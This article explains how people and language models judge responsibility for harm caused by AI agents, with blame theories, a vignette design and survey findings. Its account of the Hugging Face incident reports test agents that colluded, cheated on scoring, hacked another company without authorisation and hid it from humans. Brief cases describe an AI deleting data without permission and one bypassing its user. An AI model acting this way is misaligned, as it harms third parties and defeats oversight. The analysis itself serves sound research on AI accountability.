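# How people and language models assign moral responsibility for autonomous AI behaviour

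## What it means to hold someone responsible for what an AI did

When an AI system does harm, the people affected usually want to know who is responsible, and there is more than one possible answer. Researchers study these answers by asking raters, who may be people or language models, to judge who is responsible in short written cases called vignettes. Each group of raters sees a version that differs in one respect. In a vignette from Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a user tells an AI agent (a system that pursues goals with little outside control) to make money but doesn't say how. The agent breaks into bank accounts, and people lose their money.

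A rater could hold responsible the agent itself, the user who gave the instruction, the developer that built and trained the system, or the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system or offers it to users. One firm may be both developer and deployer, but Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that Microsoft deployed its Bing chatbot on top of a model that OpenAI had developed. They also count the victim among the parties, because American courts can reduce a victim's compensation for the victim's own share of the fault. The list is open-ended. Carro and Lagnado mention two American lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after becoming dependent on chatbots, and remark that one could also consider parental oversight and the authorities charged with protecting minors.

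### Four senses of "responsible"

Causal responsibility is the extent to which a party's contribution brought about the outcome. Lawyers start with a "but-for" test, under which a party is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the bank case, the user, the developer and the agent all pass, because the theft required all three. The test gives a rater no way to rank these causes. Carro and Lagnado call choosing among them "cause selection". They add that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense at this point, which is one reason for lawyers to care how ordinary raters choose.

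To be morally responsible for an outcome is to be a fitting target of moral appraisal, such as blame or praise, for it. This is narrower than causal responsibility, which a storm can have for a flood. *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes this sense of "responsibility" from others: the general capacity to be a moral agent, the virtue of a "very responsible" child, and the duty that comes with a role.

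Blame is a negative moral judgment that a rater makes of a party for what it did or failed to do. It differs from moral responsibility, which is a standing that the party has or lacks. Brink and Nelkin (2024) note that someone can be blameworthy even when it would be wrong to blame them, for instance because the critic is guilty of the same thing. Philosophers also disagree about what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Pamela Hieronymi, who considers it primarily a judgment, with R. Jay Wallace, who considers it primarily an emotion. The dispute matters in practice when the rater is a language model, because a model can return a judgment on a scale whether or not it feels anything.

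In *A Theory of Blame*, the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) treat blame as a judgment, distinct from both anger and judgments of wrongness. Blame must be directed at a person or group, whereas people can be angry at the weather. A judgment of wrongness concerns an act, and people feel free to make one without giving reasons ("it's just wrong"), but they are expected to give reasons for blaming someone. So a rater may think the bank break-in was wrong and still have no view about whom to blame for it.

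Legal liability is responsibility that a court can enforce. In American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, negligence generally requires a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. Strict liability does not require a breach. The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in California by Edelson PC, makes both negligence and strict liability claims against OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued, bear legal fault or compensate anyone.

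California also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. In the bank case, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in.

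*Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) illustrates the difference between these senses of responsibility with the manager of a food plant who follows every safety precaution, but whose plant still distributes tainted meat. The shipment is a cause of any illness that follows, and a strict liability statute can make the manager legally responsible, even though the manager has done nothing morally wrong. A customer who blames the manager is mistaken about moral responsibility, but that mistake doesn't affect the legal claim.

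Everyday speech doesn't separate these meanings of "responsible". In July 2026 AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), OpenAI said that two of its most capable models were responsible. This could mean only that the models caused the attack, or it could shift the fault from the company to its product. California's attorney general did not accept such a shift. In November the state sued OpenAI and described the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Malle and colleagues leave responsibility out of their theory because they find the word "hopelessly equivocal". They observe that other researchers have used it for causation, intention, obligation, eligibility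 for moral judgment and blame itself. If a study asks only "who is responsible?", the answers may be about any of these.

### The path model: blame as a series of questions

Malle and colleagues describe people arriving at blame through a series of questions, where each answer determines the next question. A rater first notices an event that violates a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it. If no person or group did, the rater may be sad or angry but has nobody to blame. For an agent to be blamed, the norm must also apply to that agent, and the agent must be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Infants lack these abilities, while a twelve-year-old may have them partly.

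The next step is to judge whether the act was intentional. On this account, ordinary people consider an act intentional when they see in it a desire, a belief, an intention, the skill to carry it out and awareness of doing so. They don't check these one by one, and in familiar situations they make the judgment in a fraction of a second. What they consider next depends on whether they judged the act intentional.

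If the act was intentional, the rater considers the agent's reasons. Self-defence or a greater good can justify an otherwise bad act and so reduce blame, while selfish or vengeful aims increase it.

If the harm was unintentional, the agent had no reasons for causing it that the rater could weigh. The rater instead asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the harm, and then whether the agent had the capacity to do so, which includes being able to foresee the event and physically stop it. Blame for an unintended harm requires both obligation and capacity, so a passer-by with no duty to act is not blamed, nor is a guardian who could not have foreseen the harm.

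Raters don't have to work through every step. From a story about a pickpocket, they can tell at once that the act was intentional and had no good reason. The order of the steps becomes apparent when information is missing or when new information overturns an earlier answer. A rater who judged a broken arm to be an accident, and then learns that it was deliberate, has to go back to whether the act was intentional and consider a different set of questions from there.

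In the bank case, the user wanted money but never asked for a break-in, so the user did not intend the theft. The user's blame then depends on whether someone who gives an agent an open-ended goal ought to check what it does, and whether this user could have foreseen the theft. The developer did not intend the theft either, but has a stronger obligation to prevent it because it builds such systems for a living, and more capacity to do so because it can test them.

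Raters have to decide whether an AI agent is eligible for blame at all, which they rarely have to do for an adult human. A rater who thinks the agent understood that breaking into accounts is forbidden and did it anyway will judge the theft as intentional, and "the user wanted money" is then a poor justification. Another rater may see the agent as only software, and so as part of how the harm happened, like a faulty brake. That rater can blame only humans. If no human both should and could have prevented the theft, some philosophers would speak of a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human seems fairly responsible and the machine cannot be.

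### Culpable control: three kinds of control, and a bias

Alicke's culpable control model organises much the same material around the idea of control. Alicke divides an episode into a mind, a behaviour and a consequence. Each pair corresponds to a kind of control, and observers judge each kind as a matter of degree.

- **Volitional behaviour control** links mind to behaviour. Did the person act on purpose, knowingly and free from compulsion? Someone having an epileptic seizure has almost none. A clerk held at gunpoint has little, but can try to resist.
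- **Causal control** links behaviour to consequence. It rises if the act was enough to produce the harm, stood close to it in the chain of events and had few rival causes. It falls if the harm would have happened anyway. When one person drops a lit cigarette on dry leaves and another spills petrol on the fire, the petrol reduces the smoker's control over the size of the blaze.
- **Volitional outcome control** links mind to consequence. Did the person want the result and foresee it, or should they have foreseen it? A pacifist who shoots an attacker in self-defence expects the injury without wanting it.

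The agent in the bank case has high causal control, since it emptied the accounts. Its volitional control is debatable, because a rater must first decide whether it could have done otherwise and whether it wanted or foresaw anything. The user chose freely to give the instruction, but had less causal control over the theft once the agent had picked its own method, and little outcome control unless the rater thinks the danger was obvious. The developer's responsibility depends almost entirely on foreseeability, which California's case against OpenAI also focused on.

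Alicke adds that observers also look at how a person came to lack control, and blame people for giving it up. He calls this process control, and the idea applies well to delegation to machines. A man who locks himself out of his house while an appliance is running cannot excuse the resulting fire by saying he was locked out. Similarly, if a user gives an agent free access to their finances and leaves it unsupervised, it is a weak excuse that they weren't there to stop it.

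Malle and colleagues map the concepts in Alicke's theory onto their own path model. Causal control corresponds to their question about cause, volitional behaviour control to intention and reasons together, and volitional outcome control to obligation and capacity together. The two theories disagree about what comes first. In the path model, people gather evidence and then arrive at blame. Alicke thinks that people react emotionally straight away, both to the harm and to whoever was involved, and that these reactions also depend on features that aren't evidence, such as reputation, attractiveness or race. A negative first reaction sets off what he calls blame validation, in which people exaggerate how much control the person had, settle for weaker proof, or look for facts that support the blame they already want to assign.

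Malle and colleagues object that nobody can call blame exaggerated without a standard for the right amount. Alicke takes his standard from philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, who disagree with one another. A utilitarian, for example, would see nothing wrong with judging an act by its consequences. Malle and colleagues also argue that apparent bias is often sensible inference. A driver speeding home to hide cocaine may well be more careless than one speeding home to hide a present, and a rater who blames the first driver more for a crash may be inferring that he was more careless.

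In a study of AI harm, a rater who dislikes AI companies might rate the developer high on both foreseeability and blame. If the path model is right, the perceived foreseeability helps explain the blame, but if Alicke is right, the dislike may explain both ratings. A high correlation between the two ratings is consistent with both explanations.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

Both theories depend on raters seeing a mind in the accused, because intention, foresight and reasons are all mental. Raters take it for granted that an adult human has a mind, but they have to decide whether an AI does, and the theory of mind perception concerns how people decide this. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) proposed that people perceive mind along two dimensions rather than one. Experience is the capacity to feel, and includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other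 capacities. Agency is the capacity to think and act, and includes self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. The dimensions came from an online survey whose respondents compared thirteen characters two at a time, among them a baby, a dog, a robot and God. A character could rank high on one dimension and low on the other, as God did, with much agency but little experience.

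Researchers usually link agency to responsibility, and experience to a claim on protection. Gray and colleagues asked respondents which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a death, and which it would be more painful to harm. Across the thirteen characters, deserved punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. For painfulness to harm, the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.26 for agency and 0.85 for experience. Gray and colleagues connect this to Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong. This implies that raters who think an AI system can plan and control itself should hold it more responsible, even if they are sure it feels nothing.

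Thirteen characters and a correlation are weak evidence for that inference. The measure is also somewhat circular. The survey wording that Gray and colleagues published defines "morality", one of the seven items that make up agency, as "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing", so the agency scale was likely to track deserved punishment to some extent. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, avoid this overlap by separating mental agency, the capacity to plan and act, from moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. They keep to two dimensions, though they mention rival theories with one, three and five.

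Perceived agency is how far raters think a system can plan, decide and control itself, and perceived experience is how far they think it can feel. Perceived autonomy is a separate judgement of how far a party was free to act otherwise in the case at hand. A very capable agent carrying out an exact order could score high on agency and low on autonomy. In Alicke's terms, autonomy bears on volitional behaviour control, while agency bears on whether there is an agent to exercise that control.

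### User failure, developer failure and loss of control

In a user failure, the harm stems from what the person using the AI chose, through misuse or carelessness. In a developer failure, the harm stems from how the developer built, tested or released the AI. In a loss of control, the AI chose harmful means or goals that no human asked for or stopped. "Chose" here means only that no human specified the means or the goal, and implies nothing about whether the AI has a mind.

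The bank theft is a loss of control. A different instruction from the user, or a known defect at release, would make it one of the other kinds, and researchers write their vignettes to isolate such changes. Real incidents are harder to classify. According to KQED's summary of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and shut it down. That looks like loss of control, but California blames OpenAI's poor security practices, which makes the same attack a developer failure. Both descriptions can be true, and whichever one a researcher puts in the vignette will already suggest to raters who is responsible.

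### Why ask a language model

People already ask language models who is responsible for what an AI did. Almost half of American adults had used a chatbot by June 2026, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and someone whose AI agent has done damage can ask one who should pay. Models also summarise the relevant laws. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has a machine-generated summary of California's section 1714.46. An editor has not yet reviewed it, and it is marked "Use with caution". People who read only the summary are relying on an AI's account of who may be liable for what an AI does, though this summary gets the substance of the law right.

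Developers also use models to grade the conduct of other models, and a grader that attributes a failure to the user's instruction may miss a fault in the system. In these uses, a model's answers have consequences whether or not it has moral views. They are still not a substitute for asking people, because a model trained on human writing may reproduce human judgments or depart from them, and it may be judging another AI.

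## Writing cases that differ only in who had control

To find out how loss of control affects people's judgments, a researcher needs cases that are otherwise alike. The harm, the victim and the AI's final act stay the same in every version. The versions differ only in who chose the goal, who chose the means, and who could have stopped the act.

The set below does this with a story about heating. Each rater reads the opening, one of the three middles and the ending.

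All three versions of the case open the same way. Dana manages a block of flats and uses Hearth, an AI agent made by a company called Norvane, to run the heating. In January she asked Hearth to cut the heating bill by a fifth, and to switch off the heating only in empty flats. In the **user failure** version, Norvane had tested Hearth and found no faults. Dana heard that the tenant of flat 12 might be back from a trip. She did not check, and told Hearth to treat the flat as empty so that the bill would fall. In the **developer failure** version, Norvane had found in tests that Hearth might take an occupied flat for an empty one, but released it without repairing the fault so that sales could begin. Because of the fault, Hearth treated flat 12 as empty. In the **loss of control** version, Norvane had tested Hearth and found no faults. Hearth read in an email that the tenant of flat 12 might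 be back from a trip. It did not check, and treated the flat as empty so that the bill would fall. All three versions end the same way. At midnight Hearth switched off the heating in flat 12. Nobody else could see this until the morning. The tenant, who had come home that day, spent four days in hospital with hypothermia.

In the middle part of each case, one party knows that something might go wrong, does nothing about it and stands to gain. That party is Dana in the user failure, Norvane in the developer failure and Hearth in the loss of control. Carro and Lagnado's bank cases use a similar contrast, between misuse by a user and misalignment, where the AI does something that nobody wanted.

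Dana sets the goal in all three versions. Two further versions make small changes to the loss-of-control version, one to who sets the goal and the other to whether a human could step in. In the first, Dana asks Hearth only to keep the flats warm, and Hearth decides by itself to lower the bill. In the second, Hearth sends an alert to Dana's phone at midnight and she ignores it.

| Version | Who chose the goal | Who chose the harmful means | Who could have prevented the harm |
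|---|---|---|---|
| User failure | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| Developer failure | Dana | Nobody (a known fault) | Norvane |
| Loss of control | Dana | Hearth | No human with a warning |
| Loss of control, AI's own goal | Hearth | Hearth | No human with a warning |
| Loss of control, ignored alert | Dana | Hearth | Dana |

The bottom two rows each differ from the plain loss of control case in one cell, so a difference in raters' answers is easy to interpret. The user failure case unavoidably differs from it in two cells, because anyone who orders the harmful means could also have prevented the harm by not giving the order.

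### Confounds and how to remove them

A confound is some other difference between the versions that could explain the result.

One confound is closeness to the harm. If Dana had turned off the heating herself in the user-failure version, raters might blame her more because she was nearer to the injury, which is part of what Alicke means by causal control. Hearth therefore turns off the heating in every version. Norvane is always further from the harm because it did its work months earlier, and no rewording can change that. Researchers can therefore safely compare blame for Norvane across versions, but not with blame for Dana in the same version.

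A harder problem is that raters may be responding to a norm violation. The party at fault in each middle ignores a warning, so when control moves from Dana to Hearth, the violation moves too. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants, who read vignettes about driving, medicine or military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. Participants blamed a party that violated a norm more than one that conformed, and in the first two studies this effect did not differ between humans and machines.

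Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans. That somewhat overstates the finding, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none, and a small one is easy to miss with 628 participants across three studies. The machines in these vignettes also worked alongside a human, not on a human's behalf, so the result may not extend to a user who gave the machine its task. The result is still a serious warning for anyone writing vignettes. Raters who blame Hearth heavily in the loss-of-control case may be reacting to the ignored email rather than the absence of human control.

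Another version fixes this by having Hearth pick flat 12 with no warning email and no instruction to spare occupied flats. If Hearth's blame largely disappears, the breach accounted for most of it. A high rating for Hearth also wouldn't prove that raters think it has a mind. *Crossed Wires* reports six studies of a machine that short-circuits when two wires touch its battery at once, although only one of them is ever supposed to touch it. Breaking this rule affected participants' ratings of responsibility and blame just as it affected their ratings of causation, even though a wire can't plan anything.

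In their third study, Meier and colleagues also found that more blame for one party meant less for the other. Raters can therefore blame Dana less in one version than in another even if they think no better of what she did. The heating set allows a check for this because Dana does the same things in the developer failure and the loss of control. If her blame differs between those two versions, the difference must come from what raters think of Norvane and Hearth. The same check works for Norvane, whose conduct is identical in the user failure and the loss of control.

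The versions also need to match in intention. If Dana had wanted the tenant to freeze and Norvane had only been careless, then according to the path model, raters would weigh Dana's reasons but Norvane's obligations and capacities, so they would judge the two versions on different grounds. Every party at fault in the set therefore takes a known risk for the sake of something else, and none of them wants the harm. The words "so that the bill would fall" give Hearth a purpose, which some raters will find odd in a machine. But cutting them from Hearth's version alone would make Dana look more deliberate than Hearth. It is better to keep them and ask raters afterwards how far they think Hearth can plan.

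If a vignette doesn't mention what the developer knew, raters will rely on their own views about whether AI companies understand what they release. The loss-of-control vignette therefore states that Norvane found no faults. Some raters will still think the harm was foreseeable. The researcher should measure this, preferably with separate raters who don't assign blame, because if Alicke is right, people who already blame Norvane will exaggerate what it could have foreseen.

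Severity is easy to keep constant, and there is evidence that it affects blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which manipulated the harmfulness and fairness of an algorithm's decisions in two of its three studies, found that blame of users depended more on perceived harm, and blame of developers largely on perceived fairness. Neither had much effect on blame of the machine. A worse injury in one version would therefore increase blame of Dana in particular, and a researcher could mistake this for an effect of control. To test whether the results also hold for a death, the researcher can change the ending in every version.

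The last confound is whether a human appears in the story at all. Raters can hardly blame a developer they haven't read about, so every case names both Dana and Norvane. Hints about what a human could have done also matter. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports that people held a human more responsible if the human had the option of taking over from the AI, even when there was no time to use it, as in a self-driving car crash. A stray mention of an override could have the same effect here, which is why the ending includes a sentence about nobody else seeing the change until the morning.

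### What people sort out for themselves

People who don't know who asked for a harmful act tend to raise the question themselves. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts about AI chatbots. The questions Banks analysed were about whether the AI's behaviour was good or bad, not whose fault it was. Even so, 17 of the 28 brought up harmful uses by humans, which one called "a people problem".

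Banks then showed the participants seven invented conversations. In one, a worker asks for something fun to do, and the AI locks the worker out of everything except work for 48 hours. Twenty-one participants thought this was bad. The other seven had mixed views, mostly because they couldn't tell whether the worker had asked for such treatment or a manager had approved it. They wanted to know who chose the means, which is what the heating set varies.

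In another conversation, which came close to a loss of control, an AI advising on whether a military unit should advance bypassed its user and reported to senior officers. Twenty participants thought this was bad, and five had mixed views, mostly because they thought the AI might have been right to put safety before protocol. Participants talked about independent action and intention more for this conversation than for any other. When an AI instead told someone to write a paper without logic or order, many participants thought it was broken, hacked or badly trained, but they blamed users and programmers less for this conversation than for any other.

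These are small numbers from a sample that leaned liberal. The seven conversations also differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell which feature made people speak of intention. Controlled vignettes are meant to isolate such features. The interviews do show that some people distinguish human-caused from AI-caused faults without a researcher's help.

### Coding mixed cases

Real losses of control are rarely as clear-cut as the one in the heating set. Somebody trained the system, tested it, gave it access and decided how closely to watch it, and a critic can usually find a lapse in one of those steps. If every lapse made the case a developer failure, almost no case would count as a loss of control, but if lapses never counted, a developer could escape all blame by pointing out that the AI had acted on its own. Chesterman (2026), in *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*, thinks the law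 can cope with many mistakes by AI agents and that the harder questions begin when delegation becomes loss of control. A researcher has to decide where that happens, and it helps to record the answers to four questions before choosing a label.

1. Did any human ask for the harmful means or goal, or approve it?
2. Did the AI select the means in pursuit of some goal, or did it malfunction?
3. Which humans had a warning, and what would a careful person in their position have done about it?
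4. Would that have prevented the harm?

A case that meets the definition of a loss of control counts as a loss of control with a user lapse or a developer lapse if the user or developer had a warning and could have prevented the harm by acting on it. A case where Hearth misreads a flat because of a known fault remains a developer failure, because Hearth isn't selecting anything. Coders should judge a warning by what people knew at the time, because almost any warning looks obvious afterwards. Two people should code each case separately and compare their answers, since the third question in particular leaves room for disagreement.

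The experiment should also include mixed cases, because the three pure cases can't show whether a lapse by the developer counts for less once the AI has made a choice of its own. One more sentence turns the heating story into a loss of control with a developer lapse: Norvane had seen in tests that Hearth sometimes ignored warnings when it was about to miss a target, but released it anyway. The researcher can then compare four versions, in which Hearth either chooses the means or malfunctions, and Norvane either had a warning or did not.

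### A real case: the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August, give detailed accounts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its employees wrote its report with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

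OpenAI chose the task to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness, and the instructions ruled out any other route. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. According to METR, their main motive was to find out how the test would be scored so that they could cheat.

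The agents therefore chose the means. To some extent they also chose the goal, since some gave up their chances of succeeding at their own task to help the others. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was unauthorised. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. A few held back for ethical reasons, and one refused to take part at all. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did.

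Nobody at OpenAI asked for the attack, but the company had chosen to run these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have and without the system it uses elsewhere to monitor models' reasoning. It also had a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed after some repairs. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that a training run had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to behave this way.

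Hugging Face had no part in the test and no warning of it. Its systems had flaws nobody had known about, and some login credentials for its site were publicly available online. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert, but by then the agents had obtained some private data.

This case is a loss of control with a developer lapse under the four questions. No human asked for the break-in, the agents chose it as a means to a goal, and OpenAI had a warning it could have acted on. OpenAI set the task, ran the system and built it, so there was no separate user. A vignette based on the case should make this clear, or raters may divide the blame among a user, an operator and a developer as if they were separate parties.

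The evidence for OpenAI's lapse is fairly strong, because the company admitted facts that count against it. What the agents in the attack knew is less certain. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more material than they could read, so they analysed it with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also checked only 10 to 30 transcripts, out of a much larger number, to see whether the agents understood that the behaviour was unintended.

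### Whom the public blamed

State officials blamed OpenAI. In August, Alabama's attorney general began investigating what the office called the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about the danger (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state calls the company a public nuisance and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

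The complaint describes the models much as one would describe dishonest employees, saying that they "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive those who monitor them. California nevertheless treats this behaviour as evidence against OpenAI, which built and trained them. So a rater who attributes considerable agency to an AI may still hold its developer responsible, and a study has to measure the AI's perceived agency and the developer's responsibility separately.

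Others worried that such descriptions would excuse the company. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* cites the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel, who thought OpenAI and Hugging Face's first announcement seemed to suggest the model was to blame.

Polls provide only limited evidence of whether the public agreed. After reports of AI systems breaking into other organisations during tests, YouGov asked people in Britain who bore the most responsibility for incidents like these. The company that built and deployed the AI was chosen by 56%, individual researchers or engineers by 14%, government or regulators by 8%, and the company whose systems the AI had breached by 7%. Another 14% didn't know. These figures add up to 99%, so either "the AI itself" wasn't an option or almost nobody chose it. If it wasn't an option, which seems more likely, the poll shows how people divide responsibility among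 humans but not whether they would have assigned any to the AI.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll of adults in the United States, mentioned the AI but asked about worry, not blame. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. These two options resemble user failure and loss of control, but people can fear misuse more because they think it is more common, without having any view on who is responsible when an agent acts alone. A better poll would describe one incident, list the AI among the possible answers and let people choose more than one.

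## Choosing the question: ratings, rankings or shares of fault

After writing the vignettes, a researcher has to decide whether raters will score each party on a separate scale, rank the parties, or divide 100 points of responsibility among them.

Suppose two people read the loss-of-control version of the heating case and score each party's blame from 0 to 100. One gives Hearth 90, Norvane 60 and Dana 30. The other thinks the injury was mostly bad luck and gives them 30, 20 and 10. These separate ratings show that the two people disagree considerably about how much blame the parties deserve. Rankings would hide the disagreement, because both people would put the parties in the same order. Shares of fault would hide it too if each person divided 100 points in proportion to their scores, because both would give 50, 33 and 17.

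Shares also make each party's result depend on what raters think of the others. Suppose raters of one version give Dana 60, Norvane 40 and Hearth 20, while raters of another give Hearth 60 and the other two the same scores as before. Dana's score is the same in both versions, but her share falls from 50% to 37.5%. A researcher who collected only shares might conclude that people blame users less when an AI acts alone.

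Asking people to divide fault into shares assumes that the total responsibility for a harm is fixed, however many people caused it. This is doubtful for moral responsibility. If two people each put a lethal dose of poison in the same cup, neither seems only half as responsible as someone who poisons a cup alone. The assumption is reasonable for compensation, because the payments should add up to what the victim lost.

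When people rate each party separately, their ratings often don't add up to a fixed total. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants rated a human driver and an AI assistant separately. When the assistant was active and the car crashed, they rated the driver 28 points lower on average than when the assistant was inactive, and the assistant 47 points higher. If they had assigned shares of fault instead, the driver's decrease would have had to equal the assistant's increase. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales from 0 to 100 for their bank cases, which showed that adding a developer lowered ratings of the user but not of the AI.

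Separate scales don't force raters to choose between parties. Someone can give every party 80, which doesn't help anyone decide whom to sue. People also use scales differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 80. This matters little when researchers compare the averages of large, randomly assigned groups, but it makes comparisons between individuals unreliable. Researchers can turn ratings into shares by dividing each rating by the total, but they can't turn shares back into ratings. Raters might also have given different shares if asked for them directly.

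Rankings are easy to answer and force a choice. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system itself from most to least responsible, in scenarios ranging from a student's wrong homework answer to a deliberate misinformation campaign. This ranking can't distinguish a person who thinks software cannot be responsible for anything from one who thinks the AI is only slightly less responsible than the other two, because both would put the AI third. Combining developer and deployer also hides disagreement about which of them is at fault.

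Some surveys ask only for the one party most responsible, which discards even more information. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports such a survey about operations that harm a patient. When the surgeon made the decisions, 48.9% of answers named the surgeon. When the robot made most or all of them, 39.5% named the surgeon, 25.1% the manufacturer and 21.3% the hospital. The second result could mean that people disagree about who is responsible, or that nearly everyone holds all three responsible but had to pick one.

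### When "the AI itself" is a possible answer

A researcher who lists the AI among the parties suggests to raters that blaming an AI makes sense, which some accept and others don't. *Blaming Humans and Machines* gives an idea of how much this difference matters. In its three studies, 1,153 participants read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant or gave a hospital patient low priority. They rated how much the system, its developer and its user were each to blame, from 0 to 6, and explained each score in their own words. Two of the researchers then sorted the explanations of the AI's score.

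Participants who pointed to the machine's own part in the decision, or said outright that it was to blame, gave it about 1.8 points more blame than others did. They blamed the user as much as others did and the developer 0.3 points more, so the AI's extra blame did not reduce the blame given to either. Participants who rejected the idea of blaming software gave the AI about 1.4 points less than others did. A statistical model that included these explanations accounted for 44% of the variation in the AI's blame. Without them, the model still included how harmful and how discriminatory the decision was, but it accounted for only 3%.

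This is partly circular, because people were explaining a score they had just given, and they would naturally give an explanation that fit it. But the studies show that an average score for an AI can combine two groups with very different views, so an average of 3 out of 6 may describe hardly anyone. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the AI did nothing wrong or that it isn't the kind of thing that can be blamed. It is therefore better to ask first whether blaming the AI makes sense, and then how much blame it deserves.

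Listing the AI affects shares of fault more directly, because any points raters give it must come from the humans. If the researcher removes it from the list, raters have to give those points to someone else.

### Mock jurors and the AI's share

To study how people allocate the points, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree as mock jurors. Each judged two of the following four cases, in which a victim has lost $100,000 and sues both the user of an AI and the company that developed and deployed it.

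- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan of an influencer uses an AI and other software to fake recordings of her crying for help, and shares them on a forum. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man gives his friend an AI's diet plan and adds his own suggestion of a weekly fast. The friend ignores the plan's warning about kidney conditions, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
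- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI to get feedback. The company trains the AI on it, other users extract long passages, and the author loses a book deal.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website. The AI finds the server full and deletes old data without asking. Most of the data belongs to another business.

The data loss case comes closest to a loss of control, because the AI chose the deletion and nobody had asked for it.

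The jurors first learned a legal definition of fault, which required carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeable harm. *Blaming Humans and Machines* left participants to decide what "blame" meant. A legal definition makes the answers more relevant to courts but less informative about what people ordinarily think.

In the first phase, jurors indicated whether the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI each had any fault, and then divided 100% among them. Before the second phase, the researchers told jurors that the AI could not bear legal fault, and jurors then divided the 100% among the other three. In the third phase, jurors learned how their percentages would translate into payments under the law, and divided the fault again. The researchers reminded jurors of their earlier answers each time, so that no answer would change just because a juror had forgotten the previous one.

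Among the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks for both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors gave it some fault in about 40% of answers on the manuscript and 37% on the data loss, but only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet. The two lower figures make sense, because there was no evidence that the scammer in the kidnapping case had used the AI's recording, and a doctor testified that the diet plan was safe.

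Jurors who gave the AI a large share of the fault did not always see it as independent. In the data loss case, one juror gave the AI 65% because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company. Another gave the AI 35% but thought it could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it".

At the end, jurors rated the agency and experience of the AI systems they use in daily life. The fault they had given the AI correlated only weakly with perceived agency (0.12, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25) and experience (0.11, −0.04 to 0.26). Blaming an AI may therefore have little to do with seeing a mind in it, although jurors rated different systems from the ones in the cases.

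### Two ways to measure where the blame went

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean blame that moves from the AI to the victim or the user. The amount of leakage depends on where the AI's share should have gone, and they compare the jurors' answers with two reference points.

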